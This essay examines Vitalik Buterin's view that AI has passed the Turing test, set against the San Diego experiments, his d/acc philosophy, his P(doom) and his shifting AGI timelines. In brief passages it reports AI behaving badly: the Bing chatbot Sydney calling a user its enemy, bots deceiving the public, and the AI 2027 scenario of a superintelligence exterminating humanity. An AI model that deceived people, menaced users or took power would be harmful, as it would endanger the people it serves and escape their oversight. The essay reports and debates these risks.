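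Apart from the test's fame, there is a practical reason to mark the result. Jones and Bergen had argued since their first study that machines able to pass as people could have wide effects on society. In 2024 they called deception the more urgent issue, meaning bots that mislead the public and the loss of trust between people who can no longer be sure the other is human. AEI worried about financial fraud and recommended teaching the public more about AI. The experiment gives little support for that remedy, since the interrogators who said they knew most about language models did no better than the others. It may be more useful to warn people that they can't rely on their own judgement than to try to sharpen it, and Buterin does warn them, though loosely, when he describes that judgement as a coin flip.

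The physicist and video-maker Sabine Hossenfelder titled her video on the same San Diego study "AI passed the Turing Test -- And No One Noticed". According to TwinMind's summary of the video, *AI passed the Turing Test*, she thinks AI researchers had lost interest about two years earlier, once they expected language models to pass soon. She had bet a friend that AI would pass by the end of 2023 and lost by a few months. People who attribute the complaint that nobody noticed to Buterin may have confused his posts with her title.

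Pantsar also found it odd that reports of machines passing had so little effect, given that the test appears in virtually every AI textbook. He was thinking mainly of Goostman, which AI researchers met with near silence. But their silence doesn't show that the public was indifferent. When the San Diego laboratory published its GPT-4.5 result in 2025, Marcus wrote his post because so many people on X were announcing that the Turing test had been passed.

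## How does the claim fit Buterin's views on AI capabilities and timelines?

In November 2023, six months before his post about GPT-4, Buterin set out his general view of AI in a long essay, "My techno-optimism". The essay was partly a response to the investor Marc Andreessen, whose manifesto the month before had called for faster technological progress with few reservations. Buterin agreed with much of the manifesto. He thought that delaying technology usually does far more harm than people realise, and pointed to a century of rising life expectancy, in which even the world wars show up as brief dips.

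Buterin made an exception for AI. He thought its rise might belong to the same small class of events as humans overtaking monkeys, because AI is "a new type of mind that is rapidly gaining in intelligence". Many people instead regard it as one more invention, like the printing press or the aeroplane, and the pessimists were wrong about those. Buterin thought AI might kill everyone. Even if it didn't, he feared that people would end up as something like its pets, or that a small elite would use it to watch and control a whole country.

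His answer was d/acc, in which the "d" stands for defensive, but also for decentralised, democratic and differential. The name adapts that of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants to speed up nearly all technology. Buterin wanted to speed up the kinds that make it easier to defend than to attack, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, without giving a central authority more power. For the longer term, he proposed connecting human brains to computers so that people could take part in superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at most or all cognitive tasks) instead of being left behind by it.

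People who disagreed on most other things liked the essay. In *Fortune*, Roberts (2023) praised its "empathetic persuasion". The Center for AI Safety, a group that worries about extinction, wrote in its newsletter *AISN #27* that the essay was more nuanced than e/acc.

### The grandfather of separators

Buterin's fullest statement on the Turing test comes from an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good. It came out in July 2024, but the two men recorded it before the May posts, apparently in about March, some two months before Jones and Bergen posted their preprint. In the transcript, Buterin compares the AI of March 2024 with that of a year before and mentions the recent row over Google's Gemini, which had drawn German soldiers of 1943 as ethnically diverse. Wiblin (2024), in *I'm interviewing Vitalik Buterin about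 'my techno-optimism', E/acc and D/acc*, asked for questions on 12 January and expected to do the interview the following week, but it was evidently delayed.

Wiblin had asked how to tell whether AI is a tool or something more like a new species. Buterin replied that it had been a tool so far, but that the trend mattered too. He said people keep naming an ability that only humans have, then choose another once AI acquires it. He called the Turing test "the grandfather of all human-versus-AI separators" and thought it reasonable to say that AI had begun to pass it in 2022 or 2023. Sceptics could always point to "the shrinking set of things that AI can't do", but he expected that set to keep shrinking. When Wiblin suggested that it might shrink to zero, Buterin agreed.

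The later of his two dates, 2023, fits the May posts. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so if it can pass the test, AI has been able to pass since then, though nobody showed this in a controlled experiment until 2024. The case for 2022 is weaker because ChatGPT, released that November, ran on GPT-3.5, which did worse than ELIZA in the San Diego laboratory's first study.

Buterin mentioned no experiment to Wiblin. In the laboratory's original report, from October 2023, GPT-4 was 22 points behind people, a much larger gap than the one he called "tiny" in May. He was probably going by his own impression of the models, and the preprint then gave him figures for something he already believed. This may also explain why he wrote in May of reminding ourselves of the milestone when the news was only a day old.

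He also went further with Wiblin than in the May posts, saying he expected future historians to start the "roughly-human-level-AI era" in about 2022 or 2023. This is a claim about ability, which the posts avoid. The Turing test alone can't support it, but Buterin was talking about a large number of benchmarks that AI had passed. "Roughly human level" was still a generous description of what GPT-4 could do in 2023. It is easier to defend as a guess about when historians will say the era began, because they often date an era from its first clear signs.

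### A milestone passed and a lower P(doom)

Despite all this, Buterin said in the same interview that he had become slightly less worried. His P(doom), the probability he assigns to AI leading to a catastrophe such as human extinction, had fallen from around 10% in 2023 to 9% or perhaps 8%.

His main reason was that AI seemed to him to have changed more between March 2022 and March 2023 than over the next twelve months. The first period ended with GPT-4 and the Bing chatbot Sydney, which had told a user that he was its enemy and frightened a lot of people into taking AI seriously. The second brought OpenAI's video generator Sora and steady improvement, but nothing he found comparable. So the wildest scenarios, in which everything goes wrong within five years, seemed less likely to him than they had a year earlier.

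Buterin offered two possible explanations for the slowdown. The first was that the big jumps had come from a single insight, that it is worth spending enormous sums on training a model, and that the leap from spending $100 to spending a billion can happen only once. This surprised Wiblin, who understood that GPT-4 had cost about $100 million, far less than a large technology company could afford, though he granted that the next hundredfold increase would be a much more serious matter. The second was that fear of AI had made engineers more careful and that GPT-4.5 would otherwise already be out, though Buterin himself was not convinced of this.

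The milestone is consistent with his lower P(doom), which depended more on how fast AI was improving than on how capable it had become, because slower progress leaves more time to prepare defences. The evidence for a slowdown was thin, though. He was comparing two years by feel, and a one- or two-point change is well within the uncertainty of any such guess.

Wiblin, whose own estimate was about the same, called 10% almost the most inconvenient figure one could have. He thought the benefits of going faster would clearly outweigh a risk of one in a thousand, but that racing ahead would be mad if the risk were one in two. Buterin compared it with Covid, which he said was so hard to deal with politically because its severity fell between that of a mild flu and a plague that killed 45% of those infected.

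His timelines were even wider: he said he put some probability on five years, some on fifty and some on five hundred. That range is surprising for someone who thought AI had already reached roughly human level, unless he believed that getting from there to superintelligence might take a long time.

A definition of AGI that Buterin later posted on X suggests that he saw a large gap between passing the Turing test and AGI. In Coinlive's translation, AGI is an AI powerful enough that, if all humans vanished one day and the AI had robot bodies, it could carry on civilisation by itself. He admitted that this would be very hard to measure, but he wanted to distinguish a tool that constantly needs people from a form of life that doesn't. A system could pass the Turing test and still be far from meeting this definition, since it would need people to build its chips and keep the power on. Readers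 who took the May posts as an announcement of AGI therefore attributed to him a claim that he would have judged by a different standard.

Buterin listed his views on AI in a post on X later in May 2024. He called superintelligent AI very risky and wrote that nobody should rush into it. But he wanted a strong supply of open models, which anyone can download and run on an ordinary computer, as a hedge against a future in which most human thinking passes through a few companies' servers. He had told Wiblin much the same, and suggested that regulators exempt models that run on consumer hardware. He feared what might come after models like GPT-4 and who would control it, but he did not conclude from GPT-4's success that such models were too dangerous to share.

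### Whose three years?

In January 2025, several news sites reported that Buterin expected AGI within about three years. According to Coinpaprika's *Vitalik Buterin Warns*, he estimated that AGI could be three years away, with superintelligence perhaps three years after that. BeInCrypto also presents the forecast as his own, quoting "It's looking likely we have three-year timelines until AGI".

The words are in Buterin's essay "d/acc: one year later", where he uses them to present the strongest objection to d/acc that he had heard from the AI safety community (Buterin, 2025, *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, an English version made from a Chinese translation). Those who raise the objection argue that if strong AI were fifty years away, the world could concentrate on building good defensive technology. But they think it is probably only a few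 years away, so somebody must also slow down dangerous technology, which will take strict regulation.

Buterin took the objection seriously. He admitted that his first essay had offered nothing specific on slowing AI down, and he asked what rules he would support if the risk were extremely high and the timeline as short as five years. His first suggestion was legal liability, above all for people who use AI, because it would encourage them to keep AI as a tool under their control. But he framed this as planning for the worst case. He also wrote that people's timelines differ enormously, and included a chart of answers from a 2023 gathering in Montenegro.

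By the time he wrote the essay, Buterin thought that laws based on training cost, such as California's failed bill SB-1047, would quickly go out of date. This was because the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 had cost only about $6 million to train, and newer systems such as OpenAI's o1 used more of their computing power to answer questions. If models could improve that way, the one-time leap in spending he had described to Wiblin was a poor reason for his earlier view that progress was slowing.

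Buterin came closest to stating his own timeline in July 2025, when he replied to *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. In its darker ending, a superintelligence wipes out humanity with a bioweapon. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, quotes Buterin as acknowledging that he had "longer-than-2027 timelines" and that his arguments became more compelling the longer timelines were. Buterin gave no date of his own in that passage.

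Buterin accepted the scenario's pace for the sake of argument but disputed its ending. He argued that if the strongest AI could cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest could fit buildings with sensors and filters to stop an engineered disease. Kokotajlo replied that there might be no friendly second-strongest AI by then, because the leading company would have merged with its rivals or driven them out. He added that even a six-month lead might be decisive. Tom Davidson, another commenter, thought six months would make little difference because factories and other physical equipment take years to build.

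Buterin had himself made an argument for Kokotajlo's side. He told Wiblin that if AI systems improve faster than exponentially, whoever is slightly ahead pulls further ahead, so a balance between many AIs could easily be unstable. His optimism about defence therefore depends on the gradual progress he thought he was seeing in 2024.

### Four years or eight

By early 2026 Buterin was describing AI's abilities in much stronger terms. In the 2024 interview, his example of useful AI was a browser extension it had helped him write, and he said it helped him most in fields where he was a beginner. His 2026 example came from the centre of his own field. BingX's *Vitalik Buterin says AI vibe coding prototyped the 2030 Ethereum plan* reports that he wrote on X about an experiment in which AI had produced, within weeks, a working draft of the changes Ethereum's developers plan to make by 2030. He attached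 "massive caveats" and wanted developers to spend much of the time saved on testing and on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what it should. Parameter adds that he was excited that bug-free code, long considered "an idealistic delusion", might become a realistic standard.

Buterin did not become keener on accelerating AI as it grew more capable. In February 2026 he said a good future with AI required that people keep their freedom and power and that the world not blow up. He still thought that people who wanted to keep up with machines that think a million times faster might one day have to merge with them. He wanted Ethereum to help set a good direction for technology, not simply add to the acceleration.

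In March he debated this on a crypto podcast run by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). His opponent was Guillaume Verdon, who founded the chip company Extropic and promotes e/acc online as "Beff Jezos". The episode, *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, has a chapter on whether AI should slow down, and a16z released it again in April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). According to Coinlive, which relayed a summary by the news service PANews, Buterin said he did not oppose AGI but thought it would be safer for it to arrive in eight years than in four.

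This was a preference, so it should not be quoted as a forecast of AGI for 2030 or 2034. Still, his choice of numbers is telling, because in 2024 he had thought the five-year scenarios were becoming less likely, and two years later he treated four years as a case worth arguing about. He may simply have taken the figures from the debate around him. When he returned to AI that May, he discussed the danger of relying on it too much with Sophia Dew and Binji Pande in *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026).

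### Has the set kept shrinking?

In June 2026 Buterin announced that he had once published a piece of Ethereum work anonymously, and he challenged people to use AI to find it. According to crypto.news, he didn't know how hard this would be. Nobody had publicly confirmed a match when the site published its story, so the challenge doesn't yet count for or against his prediction. Even a success would hardly show a new kind of ability, because investigators have for years used the obvious method, stylometry, which compares habits such as word choice and sentence structure. Buterin is also an unusually easy target because he has published so much under his own name. AI mostly helps by searching far more text, far more quickly.

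Other results from 2026 bear on it more directly. Buterin had told Wiblin that AI helped him less in fields he knew well, and the draft of Ethereum's future changes was in the field he knows best. Segersven and Henttonen had expected GPT-5.2 to fail their test in Finnish, but it did reasonably well. Spoken conversation still belongs to the set, since people can usually tell a machine's voice from a person's.

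The prediction has held up, but it was fairly safe, because the set shrinks whenever AI learns anything new and Buterin didn't say how fast that would happen. His agreement that the set might shrink to zero was much bolder. AI is still a long way from meeting his own definition of AGI, which is an AI that could run a civilisation after its makers had gone. Even in software, where AI impressed him most, he still wanted developers to spend much of the time they saved checking the results.
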